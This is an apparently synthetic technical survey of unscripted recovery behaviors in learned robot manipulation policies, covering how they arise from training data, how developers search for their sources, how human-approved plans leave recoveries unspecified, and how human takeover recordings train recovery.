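# Unscripted Recovery Behaviors in Learned Robot Manipulation: Where They Come From, How to Test Them and When They Exceed the Approved Plan

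## What a recovery behavior is and what a human approves

Robot manipulation is the handling of objects by machines, such as an arm with a gripper that picks up a cup, opens a drawer or hangs a jacket on a rack. For a long time, engineers wrote these motions by hand or wrote planners that computed them from a model of the scene. Many robots now run a manipulation policy instead, a learned program that turns camera images and the robot's state into arm and gripper motion. After a failure, such a robot often does something nobody scripted. For example, after missing a cup, it may open the gripper and reach again, or push the cup against a wall and grip it there.

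A recovery behavior is what the policy does after a failure to continue the task. It is unscripted if the trained policy produced it, no programmer wrote it as a rule, and no person accepted it as part of a plan. The last condition matters because people do review plans for these robots, but those plans mostly describe results.

### How a learned policy produces motion

Training usually starts from demonstrations, recordings of a person doing the task, most often by remote control of the robot. The policy learns to predict what the person did next from what the cameras showed at that moment (engineers call this behavior cloning). Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel*, trained a two-armed robot on wheels this way, with a main dataset of between 89 and 189 demonstrations for each of six household tasks. Their policy takes an observation $o_t$, made up of three camera images, and a short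 instruction $\ell_t$, and models the distribution

$$\pi_\theta(A_t \mid o_t, \ell_t), \qquad A_t = [a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H}].$$

$A_t$ is an action chunk, a short sequence of motions that the robot carries out before the policy receives a new observation. Here $H$ is 50, and each $a$ is a list of 29 numbers that specify where the head and the two hands should go and how far each gripper should open. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ until the policy generates chunks like the ones people performed. The training objective measures how closely the chunks match human motion, not whether the jacket ended up on the rack.

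A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a manipulation policy that people instruct in words. It is built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that joins a vision-language model of 4 billion parameters to an "action expert" of 860 million, which generates the motion. The VLA predicts motion in chunks of 50 steps, and the robot executes 15 or 25 steps of each chunk before switching to the next. Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps a second, so they start a new chunk every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest VLA on November 10.

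A known weakness of cloning is that small errors compound. The demonstrations cover the situations that a competent operator gets into, and a competent operator seldom leaves the gripper two centimeters to the left of a handle. If the policy's first motion is slightly off, the next images differ a little from the recordings, so the next prediction is a little worse and carries the arm further from the familiar path. After enough steps the robot is in an out-of-distribution state, one unlike those in the training data, where training gives the policy hardly any guidance. Long tasks give errors more time to compound, as Tao and colleagues point out for robots that drive around as well as grasp.

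A missed grasp can get there in one jump. Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FoRe*, describe policies that close the gripper on nothing and then carry the nothing to its destination. They suggest two reasons. In successful recordings, a raised arm with a closed gripper always goes together with an object in the hand, so the policy may treat the arm's position as proof that the grasp worked. If the robot's state $x_t$ after a miss resembles a state from the transport phase of a demonstration, the policy can end up with

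$$\pi_\theta(\text{transport} \mid v_t, x_t, \ell) > \pi_\theta(\text{retry} \mid v_t, x_t, \ell)$$

even though the camera image $v_t$ shows the object still on the table. The other reason is plainer: recordings of uninterrupted success contain almost no examples of going back. The Pixel policy receives no joint positions at all, so the first explanation wouldn't apply to it in that form (the arm is still visible in the images). The second would.

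Learned policies sometimes recover from intermediate failures. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports recovery rates of 30.77% for π0.5 (an earlier Physical Intelligence model), 20.51% for Wall-X, 6.45% for ACT and 3.23% for SmolVLA. The counts are small, and ACT's rate reflects two recoveries in 31 opportunities, both on the same pen-placing task. The gap between the best and worst policies is still wide enough to suggest that recovery varies considerably between policies, so an approver can't assume that a given policy will recover or that it won't.

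### When a failure has occurred

Not every wobble is a failure. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, a simulation benchmark for recovery, define a failure state by three conditions. Write $s_f$ for the scene after an action, $l$ for the instruction, and $\mathcal{G}(s, l) = 1$ for "the goal holds in scene $s$". The robot's own action must have brought about $s_f$; the goal must not hold yet, so $\mathcal{G}(s_f, l) = 0$; and simply carrying on must not be enough to reach it. They add that the state has to be recoverable, meaning that some other course of action still leads to a final scene $s_T$ in which the goal holds:

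$$\exists\, \pi_{\text{rec}} \;\; \text{s.t.} \;\; s_f \xrightarrow{\pi_{\text{rec}}} s_T, \quad \mathcal{G}(s_T, l) = 1.$$

A bowl that the gripper has knocked out of place qualifies, but one that a child has moved doesn't, because the robot didn't cause the change. A bowl in pieces on the floor doesn't qualify either, because no recovery exists. The last condition concerns only where the recovery ends, so a $\pi_{\text{rec}}$ that sweeps two glasses off the table on its way to the goal still satisfies it.

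### The plan that a person accepts

A request like "tidy the living room" covers too many steps for most policies, so designers add a reasoning model. It breaks the request into subgoals, which are steps defined by their results, and passes them to the policy one at a time. The survey *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes such planners as producing readable step-by-step commands that a low-level policy must still turn into action.

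Because the commands are readable, a person can check them before the robot acts. In Pixel, the planner is Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google vision-language model. It receives the user's request, the current camera image and a library of seven skills, each with a description, a fixed instruction for the policy and completion criteria that can be checked from camera images. It returns an ordered list of skills, or rejects the whole request if any part falls outside the library. The robot moves only after the user confirms the list, which then becomes the approved plan. Software sends the policy one instruction after another, and about every six seconds the vision-language model compares a few camera images with the criteria for the current skill. If progress stalls repeatedly, or the model detects an unsafe condition, the robot pauses and asks for help. The user can also stop the robot or change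 the plan by voice at any time.

Other groups have studied how people review plans. *SHRIMP* (2026) argues for interfaces in which users inspect, refine and validate a task plan before execution. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), users corrected a robot's plan in ordinary language and needed 2.4 rounds on average to get a version they wanted. Four of their 24 requests left them only partly satisfied, in some cases because the language model had added changes that nobody had asked for. People can therefore catch problems by reading a plan, but only problems that appear in the text.

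### What the text leaves open

Pixel's criterion for tidying pillows is that both pillows are fully visible, upright and neatly arranged on the couch. For toys, it is that none remain on the table and that they are visibly in the basket. These criteria are sensible for deciding when to stop, but they describe only the end of the step and don't cover what the robot may do if a pillow slips behind the couch. The success check in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) also describes only the end of the step. It counts "pick up" as done when the object touches the gripper and no longer touches the table, even if the robot first shoved the object across half the table.

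In *MotorMind* (2026), an approver's unstated expectations do not reach the robot. According to the planner's prompt, the executor, which proposes motions, receives only the wording of a subgoal and its criterion. If a person reads "put the plate in the rack" and assumes the robot will leave the wine glasses alone, the executor does not receive that assumption.

More detail narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Ai and colleagues observe that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle, and they add subgoal images, which are generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A picture can specify where the gripper goes, but a separate model generates these pictures while the robot is working, at least every four seconds, so a person who approved a plan beforehand has not seen them. Many recoveries begin with slippage. *Physical AI* (2026), another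 survey, notes that people can interpret and correct subgoals in words, while geometric and visual subgoals allow a geometric check before execution but can't capture slippage or grip force.

A failure can also lead to a new plan, which a person can read. After a failure, MotorMind uses a replanning prompt to get the remaining steps as text. In Pixel, a revised plan goes back to the user for confirmation. When the policy itself recovers, the plan doesn't change, so there is nothing new to confirm. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents it as an advantage of Google's reasoning model that robots can adjust their actions or retry a failed step without restarting the workflow. This is an advantage, since few people want to confirm every retry, but it also means that the motion after a failure normally runs under an approval that somebody gave before the failure.

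The monitor can detect some of this, but Pixel's checks are six seconds apart. In that time, a policy running at π0.7's pace would start 12 to 20 new action chunks, and the robot could miss a cup, push it and grip it again.

### The family of corrective actions

"Recovery" covers motions that differ a lot in what they do to the surroundings. The examples in the table are everyday ones.

| Corrective action | Physical example | What it disturbs |
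|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | The fingers close beside a spoon; the arm rises, the gripper opens and makes the same reach again. | Nothing new, if the spoon hasn't moved |
| Regrasp | A bottle held by its cap starts to tilt; the robot sets it down and takes it around the body. | The object itself |
| Push | A book lies too flat to grip; the fingertips slide it until one side sticks out over the table's edge. | The object, and whatever stands in its path |
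| Drag | A basket stands too far away to lift; one finger hooks the rim and pulls it closer. | The object, the surface under it, and anything in its path |
| Backing off | The hand jams against a drawer front; the arm withdraws 10 cm before it approaches again. | Whatever is behind the arm |
| Clearing an obstacle | A bowl blocks the way to a jar; the robot moves the bowl aside and then takes the jar. | An object that the instruction never mentioned |
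| Using the other hand | A pan's handle points away from the right arm; the left arm takes it. | The space around the second arm |

Real recoveries combine these actions. A policy may back off, push and regrasp within a few seconds, and the boundaries between actions are partly subjective. *Recova* (2026) similarly notes that correcting a failure may require undoing an earlier action, repositioning an object or temporarily moving away from the goal. Liu and colleagues sort recoveries into four levels, from repeating an action to restoring a part of the environment that blocks the task.

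A plain retry is the mildest recovery behavior and often all that's needed. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) compares two systems on a simple pick-and-place task. One plans the whole motion in advance and doesn't check the result; it succeeded 80% of the time. The other detects an empty gripper and tries again, and it succeeded 100% of the time. But in the failures that Liu and colleagues collected, policies that couldn't recover tended to repeat the failed action, and the consequences often got worse with each attempt.

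### Recoveries written as rules

Programmers can also write recoveries by hand. If the gripper closes completely, for example, a simple rule might have the robot raise it 10 cm, open it and repeat the grasp, stopping after three misses. A reviewer can read that rule, see what triggers it and work out the arm's path before the robot moves.

Peng and colleagues script half of the recovery. Their robot measures the force on its gripper, $\rho_t$, and knows its own grasp command, $u_t$, which is 1 while the gripper should be holding something. During transport, the controller declares a failed grasp whenever

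$$u_t = 1 \;\text{ and }\; \rho_t \le \epsilon_c,$$

that is, when the gripper should be holding an object and feels no load. The threshold $\epsilon_c$ comes from the researchers' own inspection of force recordings for each setup. The controller then switches to a separate retry policy. The trigger is therefore a rule that anyone can check, while the motion that follows is learned, and a reviewer who has read the rule knows when the robot will try again but not how its arm will travel.

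A rule covers only the failures it was written for. This rule responds to lost contact during transport, so it isn't triggered when the open gripper knocks over a bottle on the approach. A programmer could add a rule for bottles, and then another for bottles that roll under a shelf. *Recova* describes failures as a long tail of unusual configurations, which is the main argument for letting a trained policy handle them. However, nobody can read a trained policy's response in advance.

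### An illustration: the mug and the glass

In this invented example, a two-armed robot stands at a table below a shelf. A person has read and approved the subgoal "put the blue mug on the shelf". A drinking glass stands 6 cm behind the mug, as seen from the robot, and neither the subgoal nor its completion criterion mentions it. The robot reaches for the mug, but its fingers close on air just in front of the mug, and neither the mug nor the glass moves.

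Each of the following continuations can end with the blue mug on the shelf. Whether the person's approval covers them is a separate question. The policy might

1. open the gripper and repeat the same reach, a little further forward;
2. hook a finger through the mug's handle, drag the mug toward the robot and grip it there;
3. push the mug backward until it rests against the glass, and grip it while the glass keeps it from sliding;
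4. pick up the glass with the other hand, set it down elsewhere on the table, and then take the mug.

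## Finding recoveries that nobody taught the policy

Suppose the robot in the mug example drags the mug closer by its handle and grips it there. The motion is unscripted, but it may still be in the training data. An operator may have dragged a mug that way while demonstrating this task, or a person may have dragged a basket that way in recordings that another company made for another purpose. It may also be that no recording contains the motion.

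If a recovery comes from recordings, a developer can watch them, see which objects people handled that way, and retrain without those recordings if the recovery is unwelcome. Testing is almost the only way to discover a recovery that doesn't come from recordings. To find where a recovery came from, a developer can search the demonstrations of the task, then search the much larger dataset used to pretrain the model, and then compare policies trained on narrow data with policies trained on broad data.

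### Searching the task demonstrations

A student team's account shows how people usually come to claim that a behavior was absent from the training data. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, by an engineering student at the University of Toronto, describes six weeks of training VLAs for the BEHAVIOR-1K challenge, a competition in which policies control a simulated two-armed, wheeled robot as it does household tasks. After training on 22 tasks, the policy began to respond to failures. After missing a grasp, the robot backed up, reoriented and tried again, and after hitting a door frame, it approached the door again from a different angle. The author writes that no training demonstration contained these behaviors.

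The students don't explain in the post how they checked. Watching every recording was hardly practical. Each task came with 200 demonstrations, and a task takes 6.6 minutes on average, according to Robot Learning Collective, the team that won the 2025 challenge. If the students used all the demonstrations for their 22 tasks, they had 4,400 recordings totaling about 480 hours, which would take 60 days to watch at eight hours a day. They therefore probably based the claim on a search of labels, their knowledge of how the recordings were made, or an impression.

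A search of labels is feasible here. BEHAVIOR's organizers divided every demonstration into subtasks and skills, and they stored the true state of the objects at each moment. Let $g_t$ be 1 when the gripper is open and 0 when it is closed, and let $h_t$ be 1 when the gripper holds an object. A missed grasp followed by a successful retry then leaves this trace, at some times $t_1 < t_2 < t_3$:

$$g_{t_1} = 0,\; h_{t_1} = 0; \qquad g_{t_2} = 1; \qquad g_{t_3} = 0,\; h_{t_3} = 1.$$

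A log query can find retries after missed grasps by searching for a gripper that closes on nothing, opens, and then closes on an object. Someone still has to watch the recording of each match, because a robot that closes its gripper to press a button and then picks up a cup produces the same pattern. Other kinds of recovery, such as trying another angle after bumping into a door frame, each need their own query.

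A search of the demonstrations for recoveries will probably find few. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025), the winning team's report, explains that whenever an operator failed a step, the simulation went back to the start of that step. The dataset therefore left out the failure and any recovery the operator might have attempted. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), which used a dataset extended to 100 tasks and 20,000 demonstrations, reports that the demonstrations contain almost no recoveries. But to align each recording with the typical sequence of skills for its task, the team needed a rule for retries, which they counted as part of the current step. Those retries may all be in the 50 new tasks, but they show that a collection procedure meant to leave out failures doesn't prove the data contains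 no recoveries.

Watching a random sample instead gives an upper bound on the share of recordings that contain a recovery. If that share is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ recordings is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$. A person who watches 300 of the 4,400 recordings and sees no retry can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% contain one, but that could still be 44 recordings. Nobody knows how many a policy needs to learn the behavior, but it may be only a few.

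Even a perfect search of the recordings would leave a gap, because a policy can retry without any recording of a retry. Robots in household tasks routinely back away from furniture and turn around. Once the robot has backed up with an open gripper and the object is in view, the images resemble the start of an ordinary grasp, and the policy does what operators did at that point, without needing any record of the failure. The student's other observations fit this explanation. The policy had no memory of its own recent motion, and in one setting it could start opening the door again when it was already halfway through the doorway, which caused a collision. The same lack of memory would make it reach again after a miss.

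Another of the team's changes may have made retries more likely. Early versions had learned to continue whatever motion was under way, so the team hid the robot's joint positions during part of training, at first 60% of the time. If Peng and colleagues are right that a policy can wrongly infer a grasp from the arm's position, hiding that position would help prevent the error. The author similarly says that the team removed obstacles to learning and never taught the policy to retry.

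The post gives a final score of 1.78% but doesn't specify the measure. For comparison, BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* gives the 2025 winner 12.4% of tasks fully completed on the held-out test and a Q-score of 26%, which adds credit for partly completed tasks. The leaderboard is provisional and lists no entry at 1.78% on either measure. A policy at that level fails nearly all the time, so the team had plenty of failures to watch, but the retries can't have rescued many tasks. The team noticed the retries afterwards, while watching evaluation runs, and the post gives no count. Without a definition fixed in advance, a viewer may also mistake aimless motion for a retry, and the author reports that an earlier version of the policy mostly jittered in place. The observation is believable, and the winning team saw similar behavior, but it establishes only that some retries occurred, not how often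 they occurred or that the training data contained none.

### Searching the pretraining data

Few developers train a VLA from scratch. The winning team started from π0.5, which Physical Intelligence had already trained on other recordings, so a recovery missing from all BEHAVIOR demonstrations could still have been learned in that earlier training. Large public collections such as DROID contain recoveries, as the next section describes. The student didn't name the policy's pretrained model in the post.

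Generalist, a company founded in 2024, has made the most striking claims about unscripted behavior. It announced its model GEN-1 in April 2026. The base model learned from an unusually large pretraining set, with more than half a million hours of recordings of people wearing low-cost sensing devices while they worked, and no robot data. The company then added about one hour of robot data for each task.

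The main example is a robot that sorts car parts into kits. If a bump shifts a washer so far that the gripper no longer holds it properly, the robot may set the washer down and pick it up again. It may instead push the washer partway into the slit where it belongs, so that the slit holds it while the fingers take a better grip, or bring in the other hand and turn the washer between the two. All three are regrasps, but the first disturbs the table, the second disturbs the slit, and the third disturbs the space around the second arm.

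Generalist places these behaviors "well outside the training distribution" without saying which distribution it means. The claim is easy to believe of the hour of robot data, which can't include many badly gripped washers, but hard to believe of the half million hours of human work. People who handle small parts drop them, set them down and turn them between their hands all day, and nobody made these people restart the step when that happened. GEN-1's later training also included reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries different actions and training reinforces those that succeed. A regrasp could have come from that stage, in which case searching the human recordings would not reveal its source.

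Generalist did check its next model's training data for similar behavior. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model fine-tuned on five minutes of people brushing a block into a bowl. When the robot had a banana instead of the brush, it swept with the banana. When it had a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist reports that the fine-tuning data doesn't show a dustpan used this way and that, to the best of its knowledge, the pretraining data doesn't either. The closest activities it shows, from what it calls a nearest-neighbor language search over 1,891,392 scenes, bear little resemblance to the task.

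Generalist doesn't describe the search any further, but such searches normally work as follows. Every scene has a description in words, $d_i$. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers $e(d_i)$, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with a query $q$, such as "scoop a block with a dustpan and empty it into a bowl". The program then ranks the scenes by

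$$\text{sim}(q, d_i) = \frac{e(q) \cdot e(d_i)}{\lVert e(q) \rVert \, \lVert e(d_i) \rVert}$$

and returns those at the top, the nearest neighbors. If one of them shows the behavior, the question is settled: it was in the data. If none does, the result is much weaker, because the program compared descriptions and not motions. A scene labeled "cleaning a workshop" may include two seconds of exactly the right scoop. If the scenes cover the half million hours reported for GEN-1, each one averages about 16 minutes, and no short description of 16 minutes lists every movement of the hands.

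This matters more for recoveries than for dustpans, because a label might mention a dustpan, but hardly anyone writes "fumbled the washer, then turned it with the left hand" in a scene description. A developer could measure the problem by checking how many regrasps known to be in the data the search returns. If it misses most of them, finding no match for a new regrasp is very weak evidence that the data doesn't contain it. Searching by camera image or recorded hand motion would probably work better.

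Generalist also fine-tuned a model to put a block into a bowl, again with five minutes of data, and then covered the bowl with a sheet of paper. The robot removed the paper, put the block in, and sometimes laid the paper back on top. The company says that the fine-tuning data contained no covered bowl and that, as far as it knows, the pretraining data contained no such task in this setting. The qualifier "in this setting" narrows the claim a good deal, because people very often uncover a container before putting something into it, and half a million hours of human activity must include many lids, cloths and wrappers.

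### Comparing narrow and broad training

Besides searching the data for a recovery, researchers can change the data and see whether the recovery goes away. Larchenko and colleagues came close to doing this in 2025. Their single-task models showed no recovery behavior, while the same architecture trained on all 50 tasks showed a wide range of it, such as picking up fallen objects. Robot Learning Collective attributes this to skills from other tasks. Some household tasks involve picking things up from the floor, so a policy trained on them has seen how to do it, and a dropped object looks much like one that started there.

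This is better evidence than a label search because it is about what the policy does, not how someone described a recording. It indicates that the breadth of the data matters, but it can't show which recordings are responsible, and two other explanations are still possible.

Some of what looks like an effect of breadth may come from longer training. The 50-task model trained continuously for 15 days on eight high-end graphics processors, and the team writes that it recovered once it had trained long enough. The team also says this was a competition entry without rigorous ablations (experiments that change one ingredient at a time). In 2026, Larchenko and colleagues found that special recovery recordings helped on single tasks, but that the ordinary policy closed most of the gap as its main training run went on.

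The other is forgetting. If the single-task models also began from π0.5's weights, they may have started out with recoveries and lost them during narrow training. Either way, the comparison would show no recoveries in the narrow model and many in the broad one. To separate the two, someone would also have to test the model before any fine-tuning.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is a better template. It compares single-task policies with policies trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned, both in simulation and on real robots. The fine-tuned policies were more successful and more robust when conditions differed from training. A study of recoveries could keep this design, match the amount of training, and count what each policy does when started from the same failure. Such matched starts are now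 practical in simulation. Larchenko and colleagues saved the state of the robot and every object in the scene once per simulated second, so a narrow and a broad policy could both start just after a missed grasp.

Generalist makes a related claim about fine-tuning. It reports that improvisation, its word for responses that depart from the demonstrations, becomes stronger as the number of fine-tuning steps decreases. Each gradient step moves the model's parameters a little toward the new demonstrations. Starting from the pretrained parameters $\theta_0$, after $k$ steps of size $\eta$ on the loss $L$, the model has

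$$\theta_k = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \nabla L(\theta_j).$$

When $k$ is small, $\theta_k$ stays close to $\theta_0$. Ten steps changed GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15%, and the model that took the paper off the bowl had been adapted with a single step. Generalist presumes that a lightly adapted model can still use the wide range of behaviors from pretraining, and that further steps pull it toward the few motions in the five minutes of data. The single-task models never recovered, which is consistent with this explanation.

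The company gives no counts of improvised responses for different numbers of fine-tuning steps, though, and it would have to rule out the effect of more frequent failures. Lightly adapted models succeed less often. GEN-1.5 averaged 83% over ten tasks after ten steps, but 59% with only one demonstration as a prompt and no steps. A robot that fails more often has more occasions to improvise, so viewers will see more improvisation even if its response to each failure hasn't changed. The comparison should therefore use the number of improvised responses per failure. If that number is also higher after fewer steps, an approver should ask how many steps a policy has had, since a policy with one step may do far more things that the demonstrations never showed than the same policy after a thousand.

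### Behavior that follows no failure

Some of the behaviors Generalist describes aren't recoveries. Models fine-tuned only to place one block in one bowl sometimes sorted several blocks by color or category, though nothing had gone wrong and nobody had asked them to. GEN-1 reorganized misplaced items and reached for falling objects. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, even the paper-covered bowl isn't a failure state, because the robot didn't put the paper there.

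These cases seem to have the same source as the regrasps. A model with a broad repertoire of human activity has motions for situations that the task description doesn't cover, and failure is only one of the situations that can trigger them. Whether these motions help depends on the circumstances. A robot that catches a falling washer saves a few seconds, but the same reach toward a falling knife, or toward a part that a worker is also trying to catch, could hurt someone. The paper may have been there to keep dust out of the bowl. The robot put it back only some of the time, and a check of the end state would count a run as a success even if the bowl was left uncovered with the block inside.

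Generalist acknowledges in the GEN-1 announcement that emergent behaviors can be a strength but "also at times a liability", and that success depends on what a robot should not do as well as on what it must do. The company says it wants better methods for steering these behaviors, but it doesn't say how often they occur, how often they cause damage, or what kinds of problems it has seen. GEN-1's 99% success rates on several tasks don't show this either, because a run in which the robot improvised badly but still finished the kit counts as a success.

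All of this evidence comes from a vendor that chose which videos to show. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) repeats the washer example and the 99% figure without independent testing. At launch, only early-access partners could use GEN-1, and no independent test of how either model improvises seems to have been published. The demonstrations are good evidence that such behavior can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often it will happen on somebody else's robot.

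### Recombination or new behavior

A recovery that nobody taught has two possible explanations. The data may contain the recovery, or parts of it, which the policy then applies in a new situation, or training may have produced behavior with no counterpart in the data.

The best evidence comes from the BEHAVIOR challenge. The demonstrations contain almost no cases of a gripper closing on air and reopening, so the winning policy tended to get stuck with its gripper closed and empty. Larchenko and colleagues added a small rule that fully opens the gripper if it is closed at a stage of a task where it was never closed in the training data. The robot then retried. The project page describes the resulting recoveries as robust and surprisingly similar to those of policies whose training data include recoveries, and the rule alone about doubled the success rate on selected tasks where missed grasps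 were common. The policy had already learned to reach, align and grip from ordinary demonstrations, and lacked only the reopening step that was missing from the data. This is what we would expect if the policy recombines behaviors it has learned, because a policy that could invent the missing step would have opened the gripper without the rule.

After training on all 50 tasks, the policy sometimes reopened the gripper by itself, although too rarely to change the overall success rate much. This is the closest thing to new behavior in the BEHAVIOR evidence, but the policy could have learned it from existing data. Operators open the gripper every time they put something down, the demonstrations may include a few overlooked retries, and π0.5 had already been trained on other data.

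The dustpan is a stronger candidate, because Generalist searched for it and found nothing similar. But people scoop and tip with shovels, spoons and pans, and a model can assemble the dustpan motion from those. The company's own descriptions also suggest recombination. It writes that the model "composed" a new contact sequence, and an earlier Generalist post describes pretraining as giving the model a general expectation of what comes next when hands touch objects. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) quotes the company on connecting "ideas from different places". In these accounts, the sequence or the object it involves is new, but none of them shows a motion unlike any in the data. Given how weak the searches are, recombination is the better working assumption.

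If a policy recovers by recombining motions from its training recordings, then its possible recoveries include anything people did in those recordings, in any order. The demonstrations of the approved task show very little of that range. The people recorded also knew why a cover was on a bowl, or that the part they caught wasn't sharp, but the recordings contain their motions and mostly not their reasons.

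A direct test would be to remove whatever in the training data is suspected of producing a recovery, retrain with everything else equal, and see whether the recovery disappears. For the gripper or the fallen objects, this would require repeating a training run of about two weeks on eight processors, which a university group could afford. For the dustpan, only Generalist could run the test, because GEN-1.5 had been in pretraining for more than eight months when the company published its results. Even Generalist would probably use a smaller model.

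## Training recoveries from human takeovers and staged failures

Operators can record recoveries on purpose, and the developer can add the recordings to the training data. The resulting behavior is still unscripted, because the policy generates every motion itself and the person who approves "put the blue mug on the shelf" hasn't watched the recordings. But whoever chooses which recordings to keep has a good deal of influence over what the robot does after a failure.

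Some of these recordings come from a person who takes over just before a robot fails. Others come from software that causes failures in simulation and works out how to recover.

### Taking over before the robot fails

*RaC*, a method from Carnegie Mellon University (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), was motivated by a shortage of recoveries in training data. The team examined 1% of the DROID dataset and found at least one recovery in 3.68% of those episodes and at least one correction in 16.58%. DROID has tens of thousands of episodes, so the full dataset probably contains well over a thousand recoveries. A model pretrained on it has seen examples of backing up and trying again, though far more of moving forward.

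"Recovery" and "correction" have exact meanings in this work. Suppose an operator takes over at time $t$ and makes $k$ motions, which lead to the state $s^{h}_{t+k}$. Write $\mathcal{D}^{\text{full}}[0:t]$ for the original, uninterrupted demonstrations up to time $t$, $\mathcal{D}^{\text{full}}[t{+}1:H]$ for the rest of them, and $\mathcal{S}(\cdot)$ for the range of states that a set of recordings typically visits. Then the operator's motions are

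$$\text{a recovery segment if } s^{h}_{t+k} \in \mathcal{S}\big(\mathcal{D}^{\text{full}}[0:t]\big), \qquad \text{a correction segment if } s^{h}_{t+k} \in \mathcal{S}\big(\mathcal{D}^{\text{full}}[t{+}1:H]\big).$$

A recovery segment goes back to a familiar situation and may undo some progress. A correction segment completes the current step.

On the team's two-armed robot, data collection works like this:

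1. Operators record ordinary demonstrations, and the team trains a first policy on them.
2. The robot attempts the task while an operator watches with a virtual-reality controller in hand. When a failure seems imminent, the operator presses a button, and from then on the arm follows the controller.
3. The operator first moves the robot back to a familiar state. When the robot is hanging a shirt, this means pulling the gripper and the hanger backward.
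4. From there the operator completes the current step, in this case by inserting the hanger into the collar again.
5. The episode ends, even if the shirt still has to go on the rack.
6. The team retrains the policy on the enlarged dataset and returns to step 2.

Operators mostly push ahead unless a rule requires them to go back first. In a simulated assembly task, takeovers contained between three and ten frames of correction for every frame of recovery without this rule, and one or two with it. Ending the episode after the takeover avoids recording later steps in situations the policy rarely meets, since a skilled person has left the shirt and the hanger in an arrangement the policy would seldom reach alone. In the simulated task, policies improved faster with added data when episodes ended this way.

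The training set includes the full demonstrations and every rollout that the robot finished without help. It includes only the steps that a human controlled from all other rollouts, so the policy doesn't learn to imitate the mistakes that led to a takeover. Hu and colleagues did not change the training objective, so any improvement comes from the data.

Operators also need to know which states are familiar, so the team's software overlays the camera view with a heatmap of where the grippers were during the first demonstrations. The heatmap shows only gripper positions, but the definition of a recovery, taken literally, covers the whole scene. A cup that the arm has knocked over would therefore make the state unfamiliar without appearing on the heatmap.

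### HG-DAgger and the reason for taking over

Hu and colleagues compare their method with HG-DAgger, which Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, developed for self-driving cars. DAgger, the older method behind it, collects an expert's actions for the situations that the learner gets into. The "HG" stands for "human-gated", meaning that the human decides who is in control. If $\pi_H$ is the human driver, $\pi_{N_i}$ the learned policy in training round $i$, $x_t$ the true situation and $o_t$ what the policy observes of it, then the car follows

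$$\pi_i(x_t) = g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t) + \big(1 - g(x_t)\big)\,\pi_{N_i}(o_t),$$

where $g(x_t)$ is 1 if $x_t$ lies outside the "permitted set" and 0 otherwise. The permitted set contains the situations that the human judges to be safe. When the car leaves it, the driver takes the wheel, steers back to safety and returns control, and the drive continues. Only the steps with $g(x_t) = 1$ go into the training data.

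In the method's original form, the person took over in response to danger, and Kelly and colleagues judged the trained policies mainly by how often the car hit something or left the road. They warn that the method is unsuitable where a person can't recognize and react to unsafe situations quickly. That warning also applies to some manipulation tasks, since a gripper can crack a glass faster than an operator can press a button.

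In manipulation, operators now take over mostly to prevent task failure. RaC's operators step in when the robot is about to fail. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which trains robots to fold cloth, follows HG-DAgger's pattern, but its operators guide the robot back to a "valid task state". Safety is still one reason for taking over in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), where the operator intervenes if the robot would otherwise fail "or breach a safety boundary". The operator then picks a moment within the last five seconds, and the robot returns to its position at that moment, so that the recording starts before the error grew. This rollback restores only the robot, so a bottle that has fallen over since that moment is still lying there.

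### How much takeover data helps

On the shirt-hanging task, the RaC policy succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on 5 hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75.0% on a nearly identical task with 5,345 demonstrations. Hu and colleagues estimate that these took about 89 hours, assuming one minute each. The true figure may be higher, because the ALOHA policy also trained on 3,313 demonstrations of a messier version of the task.

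With 47 successes in 60 trials, a 95% interval runs from about 66% to 87%, so the result shows that RaC reached a similar success rate with roughly one eighteenth of the data, on a different robot with a different model, but not that it produced the better policy. The comparison on the team's own robot is cleaner. There, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as ordinary demonstrations at hanging shirts, and it consistently did better than HG-DAgger. Each of the three real-world tasks (the others were sealing a food container and packing a takeout box) had 60 trials per policy. The curves behind these comparisons count only frames that people recorded. They exclude rollouts that the robot finished alone, although these also went into training and somebody had to watch them.

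In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test in simulation. They let a π0.5 policy fail at ten families of tasks, and a person took over from moments around the start of those failures. They then trained copies of the policy for the same number of updates, either on the takeovers or on the original demonstrations, and started every copy from the same set of new failures. The copy trained on takeovers completed the task 51.9% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the copy trained further on demonstrations, a difference of 29.4 percentage points (95% interval 16.9 to 44.7). The original policy succeeded 22.2% of the time, so more training on demonstrations made almost no difference.

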